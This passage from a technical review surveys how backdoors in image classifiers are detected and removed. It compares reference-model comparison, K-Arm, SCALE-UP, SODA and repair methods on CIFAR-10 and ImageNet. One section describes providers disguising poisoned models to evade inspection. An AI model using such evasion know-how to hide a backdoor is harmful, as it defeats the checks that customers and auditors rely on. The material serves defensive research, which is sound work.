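3. Condense these differences into one distance for each pair of models.
4. Take the median distance between the suspect and the clean models as the suspect's score.
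5. Flag the suspect if its score is above the threshold that best separates the clean reference models from the poisoned ones.

For the second step, Berta and colleagues settled on the cosine distance between the models' outputs for each class, before the conversion to probabilities:

$$d(x)=1-\frac{z_A(x)\cdot z_B(x)}{\|z_A(x)\|\,\|z_B(x)\|}$$

Here z_A and z_B are the outputs of models A and B for image x. With three classes, the outputs (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have a distance of 0 because they differ only in scale. The outputs (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) have a distance of 0.53.

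The distance between two models is the standard deviation of d(x) over the images. This probably works well because a backdoor affects some images much more than others. Suppose two clean models differ by 0.1 on each of 100 images, and a poisoned model differs from a clean one by 0.1 on 95 of them and by 1.1 on the other five. The average rises only from 0.10 to 0.15, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.22.

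The inspector has no pictures from the provider's backdoor category, so the choice of images matters. Berta and colleagues tried training images, test images, random noise and two other kinds. One consists of test images after ten steps of PGD, which can change a pixel value by up to about 25 units. The other consists of images generated from the suspect model itself, ten for each class, in two stages. The first stage starts from a real image of class y and searches for features ĥ that the model confidently assigns to y, although they differ from the features h of the real image:

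$$h^{*}=\arg\min_{\hat h}\left[\gamma\,\frac{h\cdot\hat h}{\|h\|\,\|\hat h\|}-p_y(\hat h)\right]$$

In this formula, p_y is the probability that the model gives class y, and γ, set to 0.1, balances the two aims. The second stage trains a small network to produce a picture with those features. For an adversarially trained model in which fruit and vegetables activated the "horse" class, some of the pictures generated for that class looked like fruit.

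Berta and colleagues measured detection with Youden's J:

$$J=\text{true positive rate}+\text{true negative rate}-1$$

If the method catches all 14 poisoned models but flags two of the 14 clean ones, J is 1 + 0.86 − 1, or 0.86. Guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1. To test the method, the researchers treated each of the 28 models as the suspect in turn and set the threshold with the other 27.

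### Detection at three perturbation budgets

All these models are ResNet-18 networks. The table gives J for standard training and for adversarial training with budgets of 4 and 8.

| Images compared | CIFAR-10, standard | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Imagenette, standard | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Perturbed test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
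| Generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

With test images, detection was perfect in three of the four cases that used adversarial training, but in neither of the two that used standard training. With random noise instead of test images, detection was worse on both datasets.

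The differences involve only a few models. A J of 0.86 means the method judged 26 of 28 models correctly, so the whole improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from two models. If adversarial training had no effect and two of the 56 models in the standard and budget-8 groups happened to be hard to judge, both would be standard models about one time in four. Across both datasets and all budgets, the method made four errors on 56 standard models and two on 112 adversarially trained ones. A split at least that favourable to adversarial training would occur by chance about one time in ten. Berta and colleagues calculate that even a perfect result on 28 models is compatible with a true J as low as 0.80.

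Berta and colleagues also compared every combination of five kinds of images, five measures of difference and four ways to condense the measurements, and found that detection was better overall on adversarially trained models. But they tested all 100 combinations on the same few models, so the results aren't independent. They also chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after seeing these results, so the scores in the table are somewhat optimistic.

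The CIFAR-10 comparison has a further weakness because the adversarially trained and standard models differed in more than their training objective. For adversarial training, Berta and colleagues added a million generated images to CIFAR-10 and another million to the CIFAR-100 images from which they drew the poison. Generated images made up most of each batch, and training lasted the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10. They report no generated images for the standard models, which trained for at most 100 passes. The generated images came from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), which used such images to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data by nearly nine points, to 66.1%. Extra data on that scale changes what a network learns. It could also make clean models more alike, and a poisoned one therefore easier to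 spot, whether or not the training is adversarial.

Berta and colleagues report no generated images for Imagenette, where the main other change was a larger batch size. This fairer comparison gives a weaker result. With test images, a budget of 4 improved detection by two models, and a budget of 8 did not improve it.

Adversarial training isn't necessary for perfect detection either. On CIFAR-10, the comparison with test images also reached a J of 1.00 for standard WideResNet-28-10 networks and standard vision transformers, and 0.86 for ConvNeXt V2. The WideResNets used the same training settings as the standard ResNet-18 networks, so changing the architecture had as large an effect as adversarial training. Training standard ResNet-18 networks with the generated images would show how much of the CIFAR-10 improvement comes from those images.

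Results from other datasets are less encouraging, but all of them come from standard models. On Imagewoof, which contains ten ImageNet dog breeds, J was 0.43 with test images and 0.79 with perturbed ones. On a set of 100 people's faces, training images scored best, at 0.71, and the generated images scored only 0.07. Before ordering anything, an inspector can use the reference models to find out which images work best, but adversarial training might change which ones do. None of the experiments used all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

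### Other detectors on the same models

Berta and colleagues also tested existing detectors on these models. A dash means that they give no result.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, standard | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Imagenette, standard | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCALE-UP, generated images | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
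| SCALE-UP, test images | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| SCALE-UP, training images | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Like Neural Cleanse, K-Arm searches for a small trigger, but it divides its effort differently. With ten classes there are 100 possible searches, ten for triggers that work on every image and 90 for triggers that turn one particular class into another. K-Arm runs each search briefly, then spends most of its time on those where the trigger is shrinking fastest. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) state in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that large triggers are outside K-Arm's scope. K-Arm also discounts small patterns that work in both directions between two classes, since these are usually natural features. Its poor results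 on semantic backdoors are therefore unsurprising. It judged 19 of 28 CIFAR-10 models with standard training correctly, which is barely better than guessing, and it lost that small advantage on adversarially trained models.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, set out to recognise individual images that carry a trigger. SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cuts off anything brighter than white, and counts how often the predicted class stays the same:

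$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}$$

S is the set of multipliers and C(x) is the predicted class. An image that keeps its class under four of the five multipliers scores 0.8. The method flags images with high scores because a trigger usually still works when brightened, while ordinary objects become hard to recognise.

The inspector has no triggered images to score, so Berta and colleagues combined the scores of other images into one score per model. Ten of the twelve results on adversarially trained models are lower than the corresponding standard-training results. Many are above zero but no better than chance. For SCALE-UP, Berta and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest J on the same models they were judging, so even random scores would reach a J of about 0.2 with 14 clean and 14 poisoned models.

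Bing Sun and colleagues designed SODA to detect semantic backdoors. It raises the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer by 1 and measures how much the output for each class changes. This gives every class a profile of the neurons that influence it. SODA then correlates each profile with the average profile of the other classes and flags a class if the correlation is unusually low. In one digit classifier, a backdoor caused every 8 on a blue background to be classified as a 3. The correlation was 0.45 for the class "3" and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine.

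SODA correctly judged all 14 backdoored networks and all seven clean ones in its developers' tests, but only 15 of Berta and colleagues' 28 standard models. The gap may be due to the different kinds of backdoor. SODA's developers relabelled unusual members of an existing class, such as green cars, while Berta and colleagues added a category that the network would otherwise never see.

Adversarial training with a budget of 8 improved SODA's result by eight models, to 23 of 28. That is harder to attribute to chance than an improvement of two, but the generated images could again be responsible. Training with a budget of 4 and the same extra images improved the result by only one model. SODA also depends on one class standing out from the rest. When Berta and colleagues poisoned all ten classes, SODA's J was 0.14 on standard models and 0.21 on models trained with a budget of 8, while the comparison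 with reference models had a J of 1.00 on both.

The ModelDiff results are better evidence that adversarial training itself can help. ModelDiff compares two models by how strongly their outputs change when an adversarial perturbation alters an image, and Berta and colleagues used it as another measure of distance in their method. On Imagenette, without generated images, it correctly classified 18 of 28 standard models, compared with 25 adversarially trained models at a perturbation budget of 4 and 23 at a budget of 8. Standard networks' reactions to perturbations may vary between training runs, which would hide the effect of a backdoor. However, comparing outputs on test images worked at least as well as ModelDiff in every column of the results, so an inspector wouldn't need ModelDiff.

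### Providers who hide the backdoor

A provider who knows how the inspector compares models can try to make a poisoned model look clean. Berta and colleagues tested this by training poisoned models to imitate a clean model's outputs on ordinary images. This made test images less reliable for comparing models. The generated images were the most reliable, probably because they resemble the hidden category rather than the data on which the models agree. The backdoor also worked less often when the imitation was stronger.

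The most realistic test used Imagenette models adversarially trained with a budget of 4. Of the 50 suspect models, 25 were clean, 10 had ordinary semantic backdoors and 15 had disguised ones. The inspector had either 28 or 180 reference models, and some of the poisoned reference models also had disguised backdoors.

| Method | J, 28 reference models | J, 180 reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison on generated images | 0.68 | 0.72 |
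| Comparison on test images | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| ULP | – | 0.28 |

ULP trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored networks and needs many examples, so Berta and colleagues tested it only with the larger set. K-Arm again scored 0.

The best result, 0.72, means 43 correct judgements out of 50, which may be too low to justify accusing a provider. If the error rate is the same for clean and poisoned models, and the authority inspects 1,000 providers, ten of whom are dishonest, it would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 139 honest providers. The 15 disguised models among the suspects came from the three mildest of the five settings that Berta and colleagues tried, so a more determined provider might escape detection more often. However, the most heavily disguised backdoors also work least well.

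### Cost and conditions

Berta and colleagues estimate that training the reference models takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. With a budget of 4, they used three PGD steps, which makes each update take about four times as much computation, so training 28 models is equivalent to training about 112 standard ones. With a budget of 8, they used ten steps, which raises the equivalent to 308. Detection hardly improved once the set had more than a few models of each kind, so adding more would help little. The authority can also reuse the reference models for many inspections, as long as the task stays secret.

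The method requires the full clean dataset and the exact training recipe. It can't test a service that trains on the provider's private data, because the authority couldn't build reference models for it. It also can't show that the provider's other customers received clean models. A provider who suspects an inspection can behave honestly, so the order would have to go through contractors who conceal the authority's identity. The method could also flag a provider who saves money by training for fewer rounds than agreed. Berta and colleagues don't regard this as a serious flaw, since undertraining harms customers too.

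A customer who can't train reference models could let providers check each other. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide training into short stretches and send some of them to several cloud providers at once. The providers start from the same parameters, so honest ones should return similar models, and one that is also training a backdoor should stand out. When half the providers were malicious and each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It worked with as few as three providers, and the customer ends up with a usable model.

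This approach assumes that some providers are honest and that the dishonest ones don't cooperate or use identical backdoors. All the image attacks Jia and colleagues tested alter the picture, for instance with a patch or a warp, so the 99.6% figure doesn't cover semantic backdoors.

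## Removing a backdoor after training

A customer who finds a backdoor can reject the network, but an owner who spent days training it may prefer to repair it. Repair methods either train the network a little further, which is called fine-tuning, or delete some of its neurons. Most of these methods need only a small set of clean images.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

The most direct method uses a pattern that a search such as Neural Cleanse has recovered from the network:

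1. Take clean images from every class and stamp the pattern on some of them.
2. Keep the correct labels.
3. Fine-tune the network on the stamped and unstamped images together.

Suppose the owner has 100 clean images from each of ten classes and stamps the pattern on 20 images per class. In the poisoned training data, the pattern always appeared with the label "bird". In the owner's images, it appears with every label equally often, so it no longer helps predict the class, and the network lowers its loss by ignoring it.

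Weng and colleagues applied this method to networks with two triggers, a small sticker and a complex watermark. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after the repair.

| Dataset and trigger | Standard training, dirty labels | Adversarial training, clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sticker | 100% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
| ImageNet, sticker | 98.1% → 2.3% | 65.4% → 1.1% |
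| ImageNet, watermark | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

Unlearning nearly eliminated the sticker backdoor under both kinds of training. The watermark backdoor still worked on about two-fifths of images in the standard networks, but in the adversarially trained networks it worked on only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 4% of ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 rate is no higher than ordinary classification errors would produce. On ImageNet, such errors would send far fewer than 4% of images to any one of the thousand classes, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived.

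The difference could be due to the labels, which changed along with the training method, as they did in the same team's tests of filters. If the search recovered only part of the watermark from the standard networks, unlearning that part would have left them sensitive to the rest.

The ImageNet watermark backdoors also began at very different strengths. After the repair, the backdoor kept 41% of its original success rate in the standard network and 8% in the adversarially trained one, so the difference in starting strength doesn't fully explain the gap. But a weak backdoor may be easier to unlearn. The CIFAR-10 comparison is more convincing because both backdoors initially worked on more than 90% of images.

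A fairer test would be to repair a standard network backdoored with a clean-label watermark. Weng and colleagues had already trained such a network for their comparison of triggers, using a simpler watermark that worked on 84.2% of CIFAR-10 images. If unlearning had removed that backdoor too, the labels would be the more likely explanation.

The paper is also unclear about how the stamped images were labelled. In one place it says the pattern is added to images of all classes, and in another that the pattern comes with random labels. Random labels would also make the pattern useless for prediction, but they would train the network to predict classes at random on stamped images, so about a tenth of its predictions on CIFAR-10 might still be the target class. Three of the four CIFAR-10 results are far below 10%, which fits correct labels better.

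Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to resist both adversarial examples and backdoors. They report only the attack success rate for the repaired networks, which can also fall because a network has stopped predicting the target class. The repair may also reduce robust accuracy, because fine-tuning on images without adversarial perturbations does nothing to maintain it. An owner could perturb the stamped images with PGD during fine-tuning, but this takes more computation.

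### Repairing a network that the detector misses

Unlearning can work even when the anomaly index stays below its threshold, because the pattern only has to activate the backdoor, not be unusually small. This could explain the apparent contradiction between these results and those of Soremekun and colleagues, whose version of Neural Cleanse never flagged the target class in an adversarially trained network.

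A failed detection can prevent the repair. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, by Niu, Sun and colleagues, compares repair methods, including Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse failed against WaNet and against a trigger that varies with the image. Clean accuracy stayed exactly the same in both networks, which suggests that Neural Cleanse never altered them. Weng and colleagues may have avoided this problem by assuming that the defender knew the target class, as they did when testing filters.

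An owner who doesn't know the target class could reconstruct a pattern for every class and unlearn them all. This is practical with ten classes, but it might harm an adversarially trained network, because the pattern recovered for a harmless class may show a real feature, such as a bird's head. Stamping bird's heads on pictures of trucks and keeping the label "truck" would train the network to rely less on a feature it needs to recognize birds.

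### Four repairs that use adversarial perturbations

Other methods search for small changes that make the trained network fail, rather than trying to recover the trigger. They rely on the backdoor being among the network's weakest points.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) applies adversarial changes to the network's weights instead of the images. A neuron that detects the trigger is normally inactive on clean images, but a small change to its weights may activate it and make the network more likely to assign those images to the target class. The method finds the neurons most sensitive to such changes and removes them.

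Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, alter the images but look for one change that harms the whole clean set:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

C limits the size of the change, δ. All n images share the same δ, which makes it more like a trigger than the changes in adversarial training, where each image has its own. Fine-tuning then teaches the network to classify the images correctly despite this change.

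A simple version would find the worst δ, update the network as if δ were fixed, and repeat. But the worst δ depends on the network's parameters, so it shifts with each update. If H is the average loss and δ* the worst change, the full gradient is

$$\frac{dH}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\delta^{*}}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}$$

The simple version uses only the first term. Zeng and colleagues also estimate the second, implicit term, which gives the method its name. They tested the method against eleven attacks, including some with several target classes, on two datasets, and report results comparable to or better than the best of six other defences.

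*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) repairs a copy of the backdoored network. It finds perturbed images that the original and the copy both assign to the same wrong class, since these are the most likely to exploit the backdoor. It then trains the copy to classify them correctly, or at least differently from the original.

Niu and colleagues start from the observation that backdoored networks often assign ordinary adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class. They ran an attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that aimed to cause any mistake, without choosing the wrong class. A clean network's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the classes, but a backdoored network assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the target class. The backdoored network's features for the altered images also resembled its features for images with the trigger. For a patch trigger, the average distance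 between the two was 0.97, compared with 2.09 between the altered images and adversarial examples made for a clean network.

For a linear classifier, they prove that part of the perturbation must point in the direction of the trigger:

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{a\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{a^2\ell^2|P|^4+\left(\ell|P|^2+\frac{\sqrt{2}K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^{2}}},\qquad a=\sqrt{2}-1$$

Here r is the perturbation, r_P is its component along the trigger P, ℓ is the number of poisoned images, K is the number of classes, and τ is the margin by which the classifier classifies clean images correctly. As the number of poisoned images increases, the bound rises towards 0.38. A random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would give a ratio of about 0.02, so the perturbation is closer to the trigger's direction than a random one would be. Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation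 and the trigger are "very similar", but a ratio of 0.38 allows an angle of 67 degrees between them.

Their simpler repair, adversarial fine-tuning, has two steps:

1. Make adversarial examples from clean images and fine-tune the network on them with the correct labels. This works roughly like unlearning a reconstructed trigger, because the examples activate the same features as the trigger.
2. Fine-tune on the unaltered clean images to recover the accuracy lost in the first step.

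If the owner's images may include poisoned ones, the full method alternates between repairing the network and cleaning the data. It first filters the images and applies the two steps above. It then averages the networks from successive rounds, which makes the result more robust. The method removes as suspicious any image that the averaged network and the original backdoored one classify differently. It also trains the network to raise its loss on these images, which reverses what it learned from the poison. In one test, the method found 499 of 500 images with a patch trigger.

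### Accuracy and attack success after the repair

Niu and colleagues compared several methods on networks with five kinds of trigger: a patch, a blended picture, a faint wave pattern, WaNet's warp and a trigger that varies with the image. The table averages their results over the five triggers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Repair | Images available to the owner | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes |
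|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.6%, 99.5% | 96.7%, 94.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5% of the training set, clean | 89.6%, 8.7% | 95.4%, 34.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 5%, clean | 92.9%, 1.3% | 91.8%, 2.8% |
| Implicit-hypergradient unlearning | 5%, clean | 89.0%, 7.9% | 90.8%, 24.8% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 5%, clean | 93.8%, 1.0% | 94.1%, 0.9% |
| Full method of Niu and colleagues | 10%, some possibly poisoned | 92.8%, 0.7% | 94.3%, 0.7% |

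In Niu and colleagues' tests, adversarial fine-tuning with only 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images nearly eliminated the backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Their full method did about as well without a guaranteed clean set. Composite adversarial training from scratch lowered accuracy by nearly 13 points on the same dataset, so repairing a trained model seems to sacrifice much less accuracy when it works. However, Niu and colleagues were testing their own methods, and implicit-hypergradient unlearning did much worse in their tests than in its developers' paper.

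Shared adversarial unlearning was not part of this comparison. Its developers tested it on a harder dataset, where a network with a patch backdoor had only 45.4% clean accuracy before repair. The method lowered the attack success rate from 99.98% to zero and clean accuracy to 39.95%. Implicit-hypergradient unlearning left the attack success rate at 99.9%. Neural Cleanse lowered it to 0.42% but reduced clean accuracy to 5.05%.

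A trigger can still cause mistakes when the attack success rate is zero. After shared adversarial unlearning, the trigger no longer led to the attacker's class, but the network seems to have classified only 6.27% of triggered images correctly, compared with about 40% of ordinary images. This weakness is predictable because the method accepts any answer that differs from the backdoored network's. If the target class is "speed limit", a repaired network might stop classifying a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign but still fail to recognise it as a stop sign.

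### Robust accuracy before and after

Niu and colleagues started with networks that had not been adversarially trained. For one with a blended-picture backdoor, the full repair raised robust accuracy from 0.24% to 59.35% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.67% to 92.01%. Once the backdoor is gone, further fine-tuning on adversarial examples amounts to ordinary adversarial training. The experiment shows that a repair can add robustness, but it did not test whether an already robust network would keep its robustness.

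The size of the gain is uncertain. In another comparison, the same method reached 76.13% robust accuracy, close to the 77.49% of an adversarially trained network. Niu and colleagues don't explain why this result is higher than 59.35%, or state the perturbation budget. The test was probably mild, since the best CIFAR-10 networks in recent work, trained on far more data, reach about 75% against stronger attacks with a budget of 8. Niu and colleagues report no robust accuracy for the simpler adversarial fine-tuning.

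These repairs might work less well on networks that were adversarially trained from the start. Adversarial fine-tuning can remove a patch backdoor because, in a standard network, a faint change to an image activates the same internal features as the patch. Adversarial training makes a network resistant to faint changes, so PGD may no longer find one that activates those features. The repair might then need a larger perturbation budget or a search for patches.

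A backdoor that survived adversarial training may also survive this repair, because the two processes are similar. But during that training, poisoned images kept reinforcing the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images stops this reinforcement, so it might still remove the backdoor. Repairing a standard network and an adversarially trained one, both trained on the same poisoned images, would show which effect is stronger.

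### Standard networks in 2025

In recent comparisons, removal results can vary even when all the networks have standard training. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods against six attacks. They poisoned 10% of the training images and gave the defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows four of the methods on ResNet-18, again with clean accuracy first. FT-SAM fine-tunes a network so that its loss stays low even after small harmful changes to the weights.

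| Repair | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73%, 99.71% | 94.23%, 98.95% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.88%, 49.34% | 84.20%, 59.39% |
| FT-SAM | 92.86%, 2.02% | 94.57%, 34.09% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 89.96%, 1.14% | 92.85%, 0.09% |
| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 92.24%, 2.43% | 93.94%, 2.39% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the success rates of three attacks to below 3% but left the other three above 91%. One of those three was a blended-picture backdoor, which still worked on 91.12% of images. Niu and colleagues had reduced a blended-picture backdoor to 1.81% with the same method, the same amount of clean data and a similar network. The poisoning rate or the pruning settings may explain the difference. This 89-point gap is larger than any that Weng and colleagues found between standard and adversarial training after unlearning,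 so a single pair of repaired networks is weak evidence about the training method.

Iwahana and colleagues' own method resembles Neural Cleanse, but it searches among the features that enter the final layer instead of among pixels. For each class k, it finds the smallest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_s\;\tfrac12\|s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s)\ge 0\;\;\text{for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

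Here h_i are the features of image i, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. The problem has only one best solution, so the search can't stop at a poor one, as a search over pixels can. An unusually small shift s identifies the target class. The network is then trained on clean images with their features shifted by s and their labels unchanged, which is unlearning applied to features.

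The threshold for "unusually small" depends on the dataset. Iwahana and colleagues set it at 2 standard deviations below the average for CIFAR-10. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, the target class was 2.35 below the average and the next-lowest class only 0.44. They set the threshold at 3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where even a clean network had a class 2.45 below the average. Adversarial training might require a different threshold, as with the scanners that examine only the last part of a network, but these experiments used only standard training.

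### Repair at ImageNet scale

Tests on ten ImageNet classes are weak evidence about networks that distinguish all 1,000. *SoK* reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about a fifth of them used the full ImageNet-1K dataset. Its own experiments on that dataset included two repair methods, both with their default settings.

| Repair on ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
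|---|---|---|
| Implicit-hypergradient unlearning | 1.0% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 4.4% |
| Neural attention distillation | 0.1% | 42.9% to 50.0% |

These are averages at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Without a defence, most networks had a clean accuracy between 64% and 82%. Implicit-hypergradient unlearning destroyed the classifier, although it would look like an excellent repair if judged by the attack success rate alone. After neural attention distillation, accuracy was no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. An attack success rate near 50% could mean that about half of these networks assigned every image to the target class.

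*SoK* acknowledges that tuning might have prevented much of this damage. But an owner has to tune a repair without knowing the trigger, so can measure only clean accuracy. Meta-Sift, the one defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, acts before training by selecting a subset of the data that is likely to be clean. The networks in this test kept about 71% clean accuracy, with an attack success rate of at most 1.4%. Retraining on a filtered set may therefore be safer than repair for an owner who still has the training data.

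Repair can also damage a network that never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, implicit-hypergradient unlearning lowered the average clean accuracy of unpoisoned networks from about 80% to 39.6%, while neural attention distillation lowered it to 68.3%. AIBD, a 2025 method inspired by adversarial attacks, lowered it to 3.6%. An owner should therefore measure the repaired network's clean accuracy before using it to replace a network that is only suspected of having a backdoor.

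Results also vary between runs. *SoK* repeated one patch attack on CIFAR-100 ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. Weng and colleagues' gap between 39.3% and 1.2% is probably too large to be due to chance, but their smaller differences could be due to chance.

Comparisons of repair methods rarely vary the training method. For each paper, *SoK* recorded details such as the architectures, datasets, attacks, poisoning rates and the defender's resources, but not whether the networks had standard or adversarial training. Its recommendations for fairer tests call for more varied architectures, datasets and triggers but don't mention adversarially trained networks, so a test could follow all of them without including such a network.
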